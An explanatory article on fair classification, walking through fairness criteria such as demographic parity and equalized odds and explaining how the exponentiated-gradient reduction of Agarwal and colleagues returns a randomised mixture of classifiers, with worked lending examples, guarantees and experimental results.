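# Fair classification by reduction: why it returns a mixture of classifiers, and what that means for audit, explanation and law

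## What does it mean to train a classifier under a fairness constraint?

Fair classification is a field of machine learning that studies how to build decision rules whose results do not differ too much between groups of people. Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and a model trained on past records can reproduce past disparities. Researchers have responded with methods that impose a numerical fairness requirement during training. Some of the best-known methods produce a rule that decides some cases by chance, which their users may not expect.

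A lender receives loan applications from two groups of people and must accept or refuse each one. It has a record of each applicant's features, such as income, payment history and the size of the loan. A classifier is a rule that maps these features to a yes or no decision. The protected attribute is the characteristic that separates the two groups, such as race or sex, and it may or may not be one of the features.

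A training algorithm, such as logistic regression, builds the classifier from past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. It searches a family of candidate rules for the one with the lowest error rate, or the lowest value of a close substitute. The error rate is the share of people for whom the decision doesn't match the outcome. If X is the features, Y the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) and h the classifier, training looks for the h that minimises P[h(X) ≠ Y].

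Groups play no part in that goal. Deleting the protected attribute from the records does not help much, because other features carry much of the same information, as a postcode often does for race. In *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit*, Dudík, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard model on more than 300,000 loan applications without using sex as an input. The model's error rates for men and women still differed by 8 percentage points. Algorithms from Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft started, cut the difference to 1 point with no statistically significant change in cost to the lender. Most of the team work at Microsoft and the result comes from one dataset, so it is an example of what can happen and may not be typical.

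### Two ways to compare groups

Suppose the lender tries a classifier on 200 applicants whose outcomes it somehow knows, including those it would have refused.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and accepted | 48 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and accepted | 12 | 6 |

In group 1 the classifier refuses 12 people who would repay and accepts 12 who would default, which makes 24 errors. In group 2 it refuses 16 who would repay and accepts 6 who would default, which makes 22. The error rate is therefore 46 out of 200, or 23%.

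Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept people from every group at the same rate. Here the classifier accepts 60 of the 100 people in group 1 and 30 of the 100 in group 2. The gap, or difference between the two acceptance rates, is 30 percentage points in favour of group 1.

Equalized odds takes the outcome into account. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it as a requirement on two rates at once. The true-positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the classifier accepts: 48 out of 60, or 80%, in group 1, and 24 out of 40, or 60%, in group 2. The false-positive rate is the share of people who would default that it accepts: 12 out of 40, or 30%, against 6 out of 60, or 10%. Equalized odds holds when both rates are the same in every group, so this classifier fails on both counts. (Some credit papers, that of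 Dudík and colleagues among them, count a predicted default as the "positive" result, and their false positive is a good borrower refused.)

Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons, and the table illustrates both. First, demographic parity would let the lender leave its group 1 decisions unchanged and pick 60 people from group 2 by lot. Acceptance rates would then match, but on average 36 of those 60 loans would go to people who default. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier. A lender that could foresee every outcome would accept 60 people from group 1 and 40 from group 2. Equalized odds would permit this 20-point gap.

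Equalized odds treats the recorded outcome as the measure of who deserved a loan, so if past injustice shaped those outcomes, the criterion carries that injustice forward. Hardt and colleagues also proved that two scenarios many people would judge differently can have identical joint statistics of group, outcome and score, so no test based only on those statistics, including equalized odds, can tell them apart. In one scenario, the best score relies on something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the group. In the other, it relies on wealth, which affects repayment directly but is unequally distributed.

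A lender cannot usually have both criteria. If a share r of a group would repay, the group's acceptance rate is r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When these rates are equal across groups, the gap works out as

gap = (r₁ − r₂) × (TPR − FPR).

In the example, r₁ − r₂ is 0.2, so the gap is zero only if TPR equals FPR, meaning good and bad borrowers are equally likely to get a loan. A person has to choose a criterion before training begins.

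Both criteria compare groups, so a classifier can meet either one and still produce odd results for particular people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to the task get similar treatment. More exactly, the acceptance probabilities of any two applicants may differ by no more than the distance between them, according to an agreed measure. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that finding such a measure is the hard part.

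Training under a fairness constraint can now be stated in one line. The lender looks for the classifier that

minimises P[h(X) ≠ Y] subject to |gap(h)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the lender sets. For equalized odds, the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates take the place of the gap. A tolerance of zero demands exact parity. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, follows a common research convention that treats a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, and notes that the figure is not a legal standard. Since the constraint only removes candidates from the search, the lowest error rate under it can never be better than the lowest error rate without it. How much worse it gets depends on the data.

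### Three places to intervene

Researchers sort the available methods by whether they change the data, the training or the finished model's outputs. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a survey from 2022, covered 341 publications, of which 123 described methods that change the data, 212 the training and 56 the outputs. Some publications fall into more than one group.

Pre-processing changes the data before training. One standard technique weights each past case so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted records. Half of the 200 applicants in the table would repay, so if group and outcome were unrelated, each group would have 50 repayers. Group 2 has only 40, so each of them counts 1.25 times, while each of its 60 defaulters counts about 0.83 times. The lender can then train on the weighted records with any algorithm that accepts weights. But balanced data do not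 guarantee a balanced classifier, as Xian and Zhao (2024) point out in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. When Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of reweighting in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, substantial disparity often remained.

In-processing applies the constraint during training. The algorithm either searches only among classifiers within the tolerance or adds a penalty for unfairness to the quantity it minimises. Because it pursues accuracy and fairness together, it can in principle find a better compromise than a correction made before or after training. But it requires control over training, which many lenders do not have. Narla gives the example of a vendor that retrains its model on its own schedule, or that supplies predictions through an interface without showing how it built the model. Many in-processing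 methods also work for only one type of model.

Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and changes how the lender uses its outputs. Suppose the model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the lender accepts everyone above 60. To narrow the gap, the lender could keep the cutoff at 60 for group 1 and lower it to 52 for group 2. An applicant who scores 55 would then get a loan if she is in group 2 but not if she is in group 1, so the lender must know her group when deciding.

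The other two approaches also use the protected attribute, but they can confine it to training, where they use it to compute weights or measure the gap, so the finished classifier can run without it. This matters in practice because a lender may not hold the attribute for new applicants and, as Dudík and colleagues warn, the law in some domains may forbid its use. Post-processing can partly avoid this problem by replacing the attribute with a prediction of group membership from the other features, as Xian and Zhao describe. The lender then needs no record of the applicant's group, but it still acts on a guess about it.

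The evidence on the best place to intervene is mixed. On the datasets that Agarwal and colleagues used, post-processing reduced disparities to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with a higher error rate than their training-based method at a similar disparity. By contrast, in *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained models on synthetic records, generated with added noise to protect privacy. They found that post-processing gave more stable compromises between accuracy and fairness, while the method of Agarwal and colleagues kept accuracy up but removed less of the disparity.

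Narla tested one post-processing tool from Fairlearn in eight evaluations, ranging from criminal justice to student grades. It reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that started with a large difference in acceptance rates (above 0.2), and increased it in 3 of the 4 that started close to parity (below 0.05). Four cases are very few, but they suggest that a lender with a small gap should measure carefully before correcting it. The choice of method probably depends less on these comparisons than on whether the lender has access to the raw data, the training process, or only the scores.

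### The same applicant, scored twice

So far we have treated a classifier as a fixed rule. Suppose an employee submits an applicant's record on Monday and accidentally submits it again, unchanged, on Tuesday.

A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same features. A randomised classifier assigns each set of features x an acceptance probability f(x) and makes each decision by a random draw. Suppose an applicant with an acceptance probability of 0.7 applies on Monday and again on Tuesday with the same features. If the two draws are independent, she is accepted both times with probability 0.49, refused both times with probability 0.09, and accepted only once with probability 0.42. A randomised classifier can still assign many people a probability of exactly 0 or 1, in which case their results don't vary between submissions.

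The group criteria also apply to a randomized classifier, where f(x) is the probability of accepting a person with features x. A group's acceptance rate is then the average of f(x) over its members, and demographic parity requires those averages to be equal. The share of a group accepted on any given day will vary somewhat around its average.

The post-processing method that Hardt and colleagues proposed earlier also used this kind of chance. One cut-off per group may not be enough to equalize both the true-positive and the false-positive rates across groups. Where it isn't enough for a group, their method uses two. The lender refuses everyone below the lower cut-off, accepts everyone above the higher one, and tosses a weighted coin for those in between. If only the true-positive rates have to match, one fixed cut-off per group is generally enough.

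The case for randomising predictions is that it can give a lower error rate for the same degree of fairness. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide goes further and says that many definitions of fairness require randomised predictions. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a lender that refuses everybody satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds without any randomness.

People who use these tools can miss the randomness. Narla found that results from the Fairlearn tool changed between otherwise identical runs, even with the random seeds of the underlying models fixed. (A seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws.) The tool was also making its own draws, and the results stopped changing once Narla set a seed for those too. Fixing the seeds makes an experiment repeatable, but some applicants would still have received a different answer with another seed.

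The method that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018 returns a randomised classifier. It runs an ordinary training algorithm repeatedly on reweighted data and usually ends with several classifiers and a probability for each. Two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360, include it. According to Fairlearn's documentation, repeated predictions for the same features may differ, and this is intended. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method from yes-or-no decisions to choices among several classes.

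A lender that adopts the method will want to know where the randomness comes from and whether a single fixed classifier could do the same job. Its auditor has to check a system that can give different outputs for the same input. An applicant who was refused on Monday and accepted on Tuesday could reasonably ask why they were refused, and whether the refusal was fair and lawful.

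## How does the reduction turn a fairness constraint into ordinary training problems?

In computer science, a reduction solves a new problem by converting it into one that existing software can solve. Agarwal and colleagues applied this idea to fair classification. Their method uses the lender's usual training algorithm, the base learner, without inspecting or changing its internals. It runs the base learner on a reweighted copy of the loan records, measures how far the resulting classifier is from the fairness target, changes the weights and repeats. The base learner needs no definition of fairness and no information about who belongs to which group. It only has to accept a training weight for each record, which many standard algorithms do.

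The hard part is choosing the weights. The method derives them from the fairness constraint in a few steps, and the lender's 200 applicants are enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

### From a fairness rule to a list of inequalities

Demographic parity requires every group's acceptance rate to equal the overall acceptance rate. Write μₐ(h) for the rate in group a under classifier h, and μ(h) for the overall rate. With a tolerance of ε, the requirement becomes two inequalities for each group:

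μₐ(h) − μ(h) ≤ ε

μ(h) − μₐ(h) ≤ ε

Two groups therefore produce four inequalities. The lender's classifier accepted 60% of group 1, 30% of group 2 and 45% overall, so group 1 is 15 points above the overall rate and group 2 is 15 points below. If the tolerance ε is 0.05, the classifier breaks two of the four inequalities. The tolerance limits each group's distance from the overall rate. When the two groups are equal in size, that distance is half the gap between them, so a tolerance of 0.05 permits a gap of 10 points.

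Equalized odds works the same way, except that it averages over repayers and defaulters separately, which gives eight inequalities for two groups. More generally, the method handles any requirement of the form Mμ(h) ≤ c, where μ(h) is a list of conditional averages, c is a list of limits, and M is a matrix of coefficients. For demographic parity, these coefficients are all 1, −1 or 0.

The method then widens the search from single classifiers to mixtures. A mixture is a set of classifiers, called components, each with a weight equal to the probability of drawing it to make a decision. Mixtures allow a lower error rate, and they simplify the math because their error and acceptance rates are weighted averages of their components' rates.

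### Putting a price on each violation

Ordinary training software cannot enforce inequalities, but it can minimise a cost. So the method gives each inequality k a price, its Lagrange multiplier λₖ, which is never negative. The error rate and the priced violations add up to a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × vₖ(Q)

Q is a mixture, and vₖ(Q) is the amount by which it exceeds limit k (negative if it is within the limit). Suppose the multiplier is 0.2 on group 1's upper limit and zero on the others. The lender's classifier has an error rate of 0.23 and exceeds that limit by 0.10, so its total is 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.25. A second classifier, with an error rate of 0.245 and a gap of 10 points, exactly meets that limit and exceeds none of the others, so its total is 0.245. With this multiplier, the less accurate classifier has the lower total.

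A multiplier that is too small leaves the fairness gap open, and one that is too large reduces accuracy for no benefit. To find the right multipliers, Agarwal and colleagues used a method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in 1996 for solving two-player games. One player picks a mixture of classifiers to minimize L, while the other picks the multipliers, whose sum can be at most B, to maximize L. The solution is an equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

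The method finds an approximate equilibrium by playing the game over and over. The price-setter keeps a running score θₖ for each inequality, starting at zero. After the trainer produces a classifier h, the price-setter updates the scores and converts them into prices:

θₖ ← θₖ + η × vₖ(h)

λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ))

The learning rate η controls how fast the Lagrange multipliers change. Each multiplier depends on the exponential of its score, so adding to the score scales the multiplier by a factor. Multipliers on violated constraints grow relative to the others, and multipliers on constraints with room to spare shrink. This update rule, called exponentiated gradient, gives the algorithm its name.

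In the first round, all scores are zero and all four multipliers are B/5. Each group's two multipliers cancel, so the base learner trains the ordinary, unconstrained classifier. Suppose this classifier has the acceptance rates above, and set ε = 0.05, B = 10 and η = 1/6. The multipliers on the two broken limits then rise from 2.00 to about 2.05, and the other two fall to about 1.95. Training depends on each group's net multiplier, which is the multiplier on its acceptance rate being too high minus the one on its being too low. This is now about 0.1 for group 1 and −0.1 for group 2.

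### One round, with numbers

The trainer now needs the classifier that minimizes L for these Lagrange multipliers. The value of L for a mixture is a weighted average of its components' values, so no mixture can do better than its best component. The trainer can therefore look for a single classifier, which takes only one call to the base learner.

That call is a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which each record has its own cost for the answer no (C⁰) and for the answer yes (C¹). For demographic parity the costs are

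C⁰ = 1{Y ≠ 0}

C¹ = 1{Y ≠ 1} + λ_A/p_A − Σₐ λₐ

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so it counts ordinary errors. λₐ is the net penalty for group a, A is the applicant's own group, and p_A is that group's share of the records. The term λ_A/p_A penalizes raising the group's acceptance rate. Dividing by p_A makes the penalty larger for small groups, because one more acceptance changes their rate more. The final sum accounts for the effect of each acceptance on the overall rate.

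With two groups of equal size and net multipliers of 0.1 and −0.1, accepting someone from group 1 adds 0.1/0.5 − 0 = 0.2 to the loss, and accepting someone from group 2 subtracts 0.2 from it. Net multipliers of 0.2 and 0 give the same result (0.2/0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2), because only the difference between the two multipliers matters when the groups are the same size.

The method turns costs into training data by labeling each record with the answer that has the lower cost and weighting the record by the difference between the two costs.

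| Record | Cost of no | Cost of yes | Training label | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | yes | 0.8 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 0 | 1.2 | no | 1.2 |
| Group 2, repaid | 1 | −0.2 | yes | 1.2 |
| Group 2, defaulted | 0 | 0.8 | no | 0.8 |

The lender can give this table's labels and weights to logistic regression, or to any other base learner that accepts weights. With ordinary training, the classifier accepts a set of applicants with identical features if more than half of them repay. With the new weights, the threshold is 60% if they all belong to group 1 and 40% if they all belong to group 2. If three quarters of them belong to group 1, the average surcharge is 0.1 and the threshold is 55%. A classifier that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input can therefore still move towards parity, by becoming stricter with features that are common in group 1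 and more lenient with features that are common in group 2.

Larger multipliers can change the labels as well as the weights. Suppose the multipliers are 1.2 and 0. For a group 1 applicant who repaid, the penalty is 1 for no and 1.2 for yes, so the base learner receives that record with the label no and a weight of 0.2. For a group 2 applicant who defaulted, the penalty is −0.2 for yes and 0 for no, so that record gets the label yes. All of group 1 then has the label no, and all of group 2 has the label yes. If the group is among the features, the classifier with the lowest total penalty refuses everyone in group 1 and accepts everyone in group 2. No lender could defend this rule by itself, but the algorithm can include it as a component because the constraint applies only to the mixture.

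For equalized odds, the surcharge also depends on the outcome:

C¹ = 1{Y ≠ 1} + λ₍A,Y₎/p₍A,Y₎ − Σₐ λ₍a,Y₎/p_Y

Here p₍A,Y₎ is the share of records with that group and outcome, and p_Y is the share with that outcome. In the lender's data, group 1 repayers make up 0.3 of the records and group 2 repayers 0.2, so repayers make up 0.5 in all. A net Lagrange multiplier of 0.1 on group 1's true-positive rate adds 0.1/0.3 − 0.1/0.5, or about 0.13, to the cost of accepting a group 1 repayer. It lowers the cost of accepting a group 2 repayer by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and doesn't change the costs for defaulters.

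### Averaging the rounds and deciding when to stop

If one round's classifier favours group 1, the rising penalties can overcorrect and produce a classifier that favours group 2 a few rounds later. The algorithm therefore returns an average of the classifiers from all rounds. After t rounds, each round's classifier has a weight of 1/t, and if the base learner returned the same classifier in several rounds, those weights are added together. The algorithm also averages the penalties.

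The exponentiated-gradient rule is a "no-regret" rule, meaning that over many rounds it does almost as well as the best fixed set of penalties chosen in hindsight. Freund and Schapire showed that if one player follows such a rule and the other always gives a best response, their average choices approach an equilibrium, even if their choices in individual rounds do not.

The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than ν, a small amount the user chooses in advance, by switching from its average strategy to its best alternative. The best alternative is easy to find for the player that sets the penalties for violating the fairness limits. It puts the maximum total penalty on the most violated limit, or sets every penalty to zero if the mixture is within all the limits. Finding the trainer's best alternative takes another call to the base learner, using the average penalties.

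### How long it takes and how close it gets

Agarwal and colleagues proved a limit on the larger of the two possible gains after t rounds:

νₜ ≤ B log(K + 1)/(ηt) + ηρ²B

If η = ν/(2ρ²B), the algorithm stops within 4ρ²B² log(K + 1)/ν² rounds, where K is the number of inequalities and ρ is the largest amount by which a single classifier can violate one of them. For demographic parity and equalized odds, ρ is at most 2. Adding a few more groups raises this bound only slightly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of K. Doubling the budget B or halving the precision ν quadruples it. For two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the formula gives about 26 million rounds. That is a worst case, and practical versions cap the number of rounds; the 2026 paper *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* includes such a cap in its pseudocode.

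A further theorem concerns people outside the training data. Let Q* be the most accurate mixture that meets the constraints in the true population, and Q̂ the mixture that the algorithm returns. With high probability,

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + Õ(n^−α)

γₖ(Q̂) ≤ cₖ + (1 + 2ν)/B + Σⱼ |Mₖⱼ| Õ(nⱼ^−α)

where γₖ(Q̂) is the left-hand side of inequality k, n is the number of records, and nⱼ is the number that go into average j. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms, and α is ½ for most families of classifiers. In words, the error rate is close to the best possible, and the mixture exceeds each fairness limit by at most a small amount. Part of the shortfall comes from stopping early and from the cap on prices, and more computing can reduce it. The rest comes from having limited data.

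These guarantees can be weak. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the term (1 + 2ν)/B is 0.102, so the theorem allows the mixture to exceed its tolerance by about 10 percentage points before any sampling error. Raising B to 100 cuts this to about 1 point but multiplies the worst-case number of rounds by 100. The sampling term depends on the size of each group, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest group. With α = ½, a group needs four times as many records to halve that term.

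The proof also assumes that the base learner finds the classifier with the lowest cost. Logistic regression doesn't quite do this, because it minimises a smooth substitute for the error rate. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach* allows the base learner to fall short by τ in each round, and τ appears in the final bound. Finally, the training records have to come from the same population as future applicants. This is a problem in lending, because a lender observes repayment only for people it accepted.

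### Which definitions of fairness fit

A fairness definition fits the scheme if it sets linear limits on averages and the classifier does not affect who is counted in each average. Demographic parity, equalized odds, equality of opportunity (which requires only equal true-positive rates) and equal overall accuracy across groups all qualify. A rule about ratios can also qualify. For example, "Group 2's rate must be at least 80% of group 1's" becomes 0.8μ₁ − μ₂ ≤ 0, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two groups' rates.

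Predictive parity does not fit the reduction. It requires that, among the people a classifier accepts, the same share repay in every group. The lender's original classifier happens to meet it, since 48 of the 60 people it accepted from group 1 and 24 of the 30 from group 2 would repay, which is 80% in both groups. But the denominator is the number of people accepted, which changes with the classifier, so mixing classifiers no longer averages their rates. Suppose one component accepts 10 people, of whom 9 repay, and another accepts 90, of whom 45 repay. Their repayment rates are 90% and 50%, which average to 70%. An equal mixture accepts 50 people on average, of whom 27 repay, so its rate is 54%.

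Calibration fails for the same reason. It requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, among people with a score of 70%, 70% should repay in each group. The score determines which people are included in that comparison.

A user can impose several fairness definitions at once, as long as each fits the reduction. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the guarantees become empty if the definitions contradict each other. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach* includes a version that imposes demographic parity and equalized odds together, and the tolerances then matter a great deal. In the lender's data, the groups' repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points. If true-positive and false-positive rates are equal across groups and approval rates may differ by at most 5 points, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 25 points. With the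 lender's original classifier, the difference was 50 points in each group.

### Extensions to more groups, scores and classes

The original algorithm keeps penalty weights for every group, which becomes impractical when there are very many groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, showed why someone might want that many. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but refuses every Black woman. Protecting such combinations can require a great many groups, because twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million of them.

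Kearns and colleagues replace the list of penalties with a search. In each round, an "auditor" looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, which is itself a cost-sensitive classification problem that a standard learner can attempt. The version proven to run in polynomial time is slow per round, so they ran a simpler one that is proven to converge only in the limit. They tested it on crime data with 18 protected attributes and reported that it could reduce subgroup violations while keeping a useful error rate. However, they also proved that finding the worst subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, so violations may exist even when the auditor finds none. Their measure also multiplies each violation by the size of the subgroup. With a limit of 0.005, a subgroup whose relevant members make up 1% of the population could have a false-positive rate 50 percentage points from the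 average and still meet the limit.

Many lenders want a score that a loan officer can use rather than a yes or no. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) required the whole distribution of scores to match across groups. That amounts to demographic parity at every possible cut-off, which is infinitely many constraints, so they used a finite grid of cut-offs. They then trained on questions of the form "is this person's score at least z?", which are again cost-sensitive classification problems. If the scores meet the original requirement exactly, the lender can pick any cut-off later and still have demographic parity.

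Neural networks learn by following gradients, making small changes that reduce the loss, but an acceptance rate is a count and doesn't respond to a tiny change in the model. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) therefore let the two players use different formulas. One player trains the model using a smooth approximation of each constraint, while the other sets the penalties for violations using the true counts. They tested this with linear models on census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year and aiming for each group's true-positive rate to be at least 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the rate for Black people was 81.6% of the overall rate, and the test error was 14.2%. Their method raised this ratio to 94.9% at the same error. When both players used the approximation, the ratio overshot to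 111% and the error rose to 15.5%. They also cut the mixture from 100 models to 3 by solving a small linear program, without making it less accurate.

Two papers from 2026 deal with decisions with more than two possible answers. In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach*, each record gets one weight per class, and the base learner trains on the class with the largest weight. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* keeps the game but updates a model with a few gradient steps per round instead of training a new classifier from scratch. In *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization*, Alabi (2019) studied how much extra data a reduction needs if its output must reveal little about any one person's record.

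### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested their algorithm on four data sets, and used a random 75% of each for training and 25% for testing.

| Data set | Examples | What the classifier predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | Earning more than $50,000 a year | Gender |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
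| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

COMPAS is a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, and the news organisation ProPublica published the records. The experiments also used the Adult data with four groups, formed from gender and a two-way split by race. The base learners were logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. The comparison methods were unconstrained training and the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. For demographic parity, the comparison also included two pre-processing methods, one that reweights the records and one that changes the labels of people near the decision boundary.

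The reduction matched or beat the alternatives on all four data sets, within statistical uncertainty. Another method often beat relabelling on both accuracy and fairness. Almost every method reduced disparity considerably with little loss of accuracy, although the error rate rose more on the Dutch census data than elsewhere. So the reduction's advantage was mostly that a user can choose any tolerance. The experiments covered tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1.

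Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute as a feature, because post-processing needs it at decision time. A lender therefore cannot tell from their comparison how well the reduction performs without the attribute. They also described a simpler variant that tries a grid of penalty weights and returns one classifier.

### Later tests

The algorithm is still regularly used, both as a standard method and as a baseline for new ones. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), for example, applies it to models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid use disorder. But its frequent appearance in comparisons is not strong evidence of quality. Defrance, Bied and colleagues observe in *BiMi Sheets* (2025) that researchers usually test new methods against a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. They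 also cite research showing that the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data sets are unsuitable for benchmarking fairness methods. Two of the four data sets used to test the algorithm in 2018 are among these three.

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach* used the same three data sets to test yes-or-no predictions, running the original algorithm with logistic regression. With three measures of disparity, this gave nine comparisons, each identifying the methods that no other method beat on both accuracy and fairness. The equalized-odds version of the original algorithm was among them in eight comparisons and the demographic-parity version in six. Plain logistic regression was among them in all nine because it was the most accurate. On the Adult data, the demographic-parity version made the two measures based on error rates worse than with no correction. This reflects a known conflict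 between the criteria, not a fault in the algorithm, but a lender that reports only the demographic-parity gap would miss it.

The choice of base learner also seems to matter more than the theory suggests. In the tests with several classes, the generalised algorithm did better than a rival pre-processing method when the base learner was XGBoost, which builds boosted trees. The rival did better with random forests, which average many independently built trees. The paper attributes this to random forests responding to the changing weights in jumps, which makes the updates to the fairness penalties noisy. The comparison covers only one rival method, so it is weak evidence for this.

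The assumptions may also explain the weaker result that Angelozzi and Arcolezi found with privacy-protected synthetic records. The algorithm met its constraint on synthetic people, and the guarantee does not cover a different population.

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids the repeated training by using a general model for tabular data, pre-trained on artificial fairness tasks. A bank would give the model its past records, mark gender as the protected attribute and get predictions in a single pass, without training anything. In tests on US census survey data, the model improved fairness measures by 32–75% relative to the strongest competing model of the same kind, and accuracy fell by 2–11%. A penalty weight sets the strength of the correction during pre-training, so the bank cannot choose its own tolerance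 as it can with the reduction.

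## Why is the answer a mixture and not one classifier?

A mixture of two classifiers can often meet a fairness limit without the large loss of accuracy that a single classifier would require. Suppose a lender has two groups of applicants of equal size, and 30% of all applicants would repay. The lender's base learner can produce three classifiers.

| Classifier | Accepts in group 1 | Accepts in group 2 | Gap | Error rate |
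|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 40% | 20% | +0.20 | 0.10 |
| h₂ | 25% | 35% | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.30 |

The most accurate classifier, h₁, favours group 1 by 20 points. The second, h₂, overcorrects and favours group 2 by 10. If the lender requires a gap of zero and has to pick one of the three, it must pick the third, which refuses everyone, including every applicant who would repay.

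The lender can instead make a random draw for each applicant, using h₁ with probability 1/3 and h₂ with probability 2/3. This mixture has

gap = 1/3 × 0.20 + 2/3 × (−0.10) = 0

error = 1/3 × 0.10 + 2/3 × 0.16 = 0.14

It accepts 30% of each group on average and makes less than half as many errors as refusing everyone.

Agarwal and colleagues show that the mixture's acceptance rate for a group is the weighted average of its classifiers' rates, because the classifier is drawn without regard to who the applicant is. If h₁ accepts 40% of group 1 and handles a random third of that group's cases, it contributes a third of 40%, or about 13 percentage points, to the group's acceptance rate.

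Each classifier can be drawn as a dot on a graph, with its gap on the horizontal axis and its error rate on the vertical axis. Mixing two classifiers gives every point on the straight line between their dots, and mixing three gives every point in the triangle. All the possible mixtures together form a filled-in shape, and the best mixture with a gap of zero is the lowest point of that shape where the gap is zero. A single classifier can match it only if its dot lies exactly at that point.

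Between h₁ and h₂, the lower edge of the shape is the line error = 0.14 − 0.2 × gap. Each extra point of gap that the lender tolerates therefore lowers the error by 0.2 points, until h₁ alone is within the limit.

| Largest permitted gap | Weight on h₁ | Error of best mixture | Error of best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.30 (refuse everyone) |
| 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.30 (refuse everyone) |
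| 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.12 | 0.16 (h₂) |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 (h₁) |

### How many people does the draw affect?

The draw only matters to applicants about whom h₁ and h₂ disagree, who make up at least 15% of all applicants. Going from h₁ to h₂ moves the gap by 30 points, from +20 to −10, because group 1's acceptance rate falls by 15 points and group 2's rises by 15. A group's rate can only change by 15 points if at least 15% of its members get a different answer. The minimum would be the same if the whole change fell on one group, because 30% of half the applicants is also 15% of the total.

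The two classifiers usually disagree about more applicants than this, because some disagreements cancel out. If h₂ refuses one member of group 1 whom h₁ accepts, and accepts another whom h₁ refuses, the group's acceptance rate stays the same. From here on, we assume that h₁ and h₂ disagree about 20% of applicants.

Out of 1,000 applicants, 800 then get the same answer from both classifiers, so their acceptance probability is 0 or 1. The outcomes for the other 200 depend on the draw. Since each classifier accepts 300 people, only h₁ accepts 100 of these 200, giving them an acceptance probability of 1/3, and only h₂ accepts the other 100, giving them a probability of 2/3.

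For each of these 200 people, exactly one of the two classifiers is right. Because h₂ makes 60 more errors than h₁, h₁ is right on 130 of them and h₂ is right on 70. Both are wrong on 30 of the other 800.

### Why doesn't the algorithm settle on a fair classifier?

When the gap has weight p, the error plus the weighted gap is 0.10 + 0.2p for h₁, 0.16 − 0.1p for h₂ and 0.30 for refusing everyone. The base learner returns the classifier with the lowest total, which is h₁ if p is below 0.2 and h₂ if p is above it. No value of p makes the base learner return a classifier with a gap of zero.

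The penalty therefore moves back and forth across 0.2. The table shows a simplified version of the algorithm, starting late in the run, when the penalty is 0.19. After each round, this version adds a fifth of the latest gap to the penalty.

| Round | Price | Total for h₁ | Total for h₂ | Classifier returned | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.138 | 0.141 | h₁ | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.146 | 0.137 | h₂ | −0.02 |
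| 3 | 0.21 | 0.142 | 0.139 | h₂ | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.138 | 0.141 | h₁ | +0.04 |

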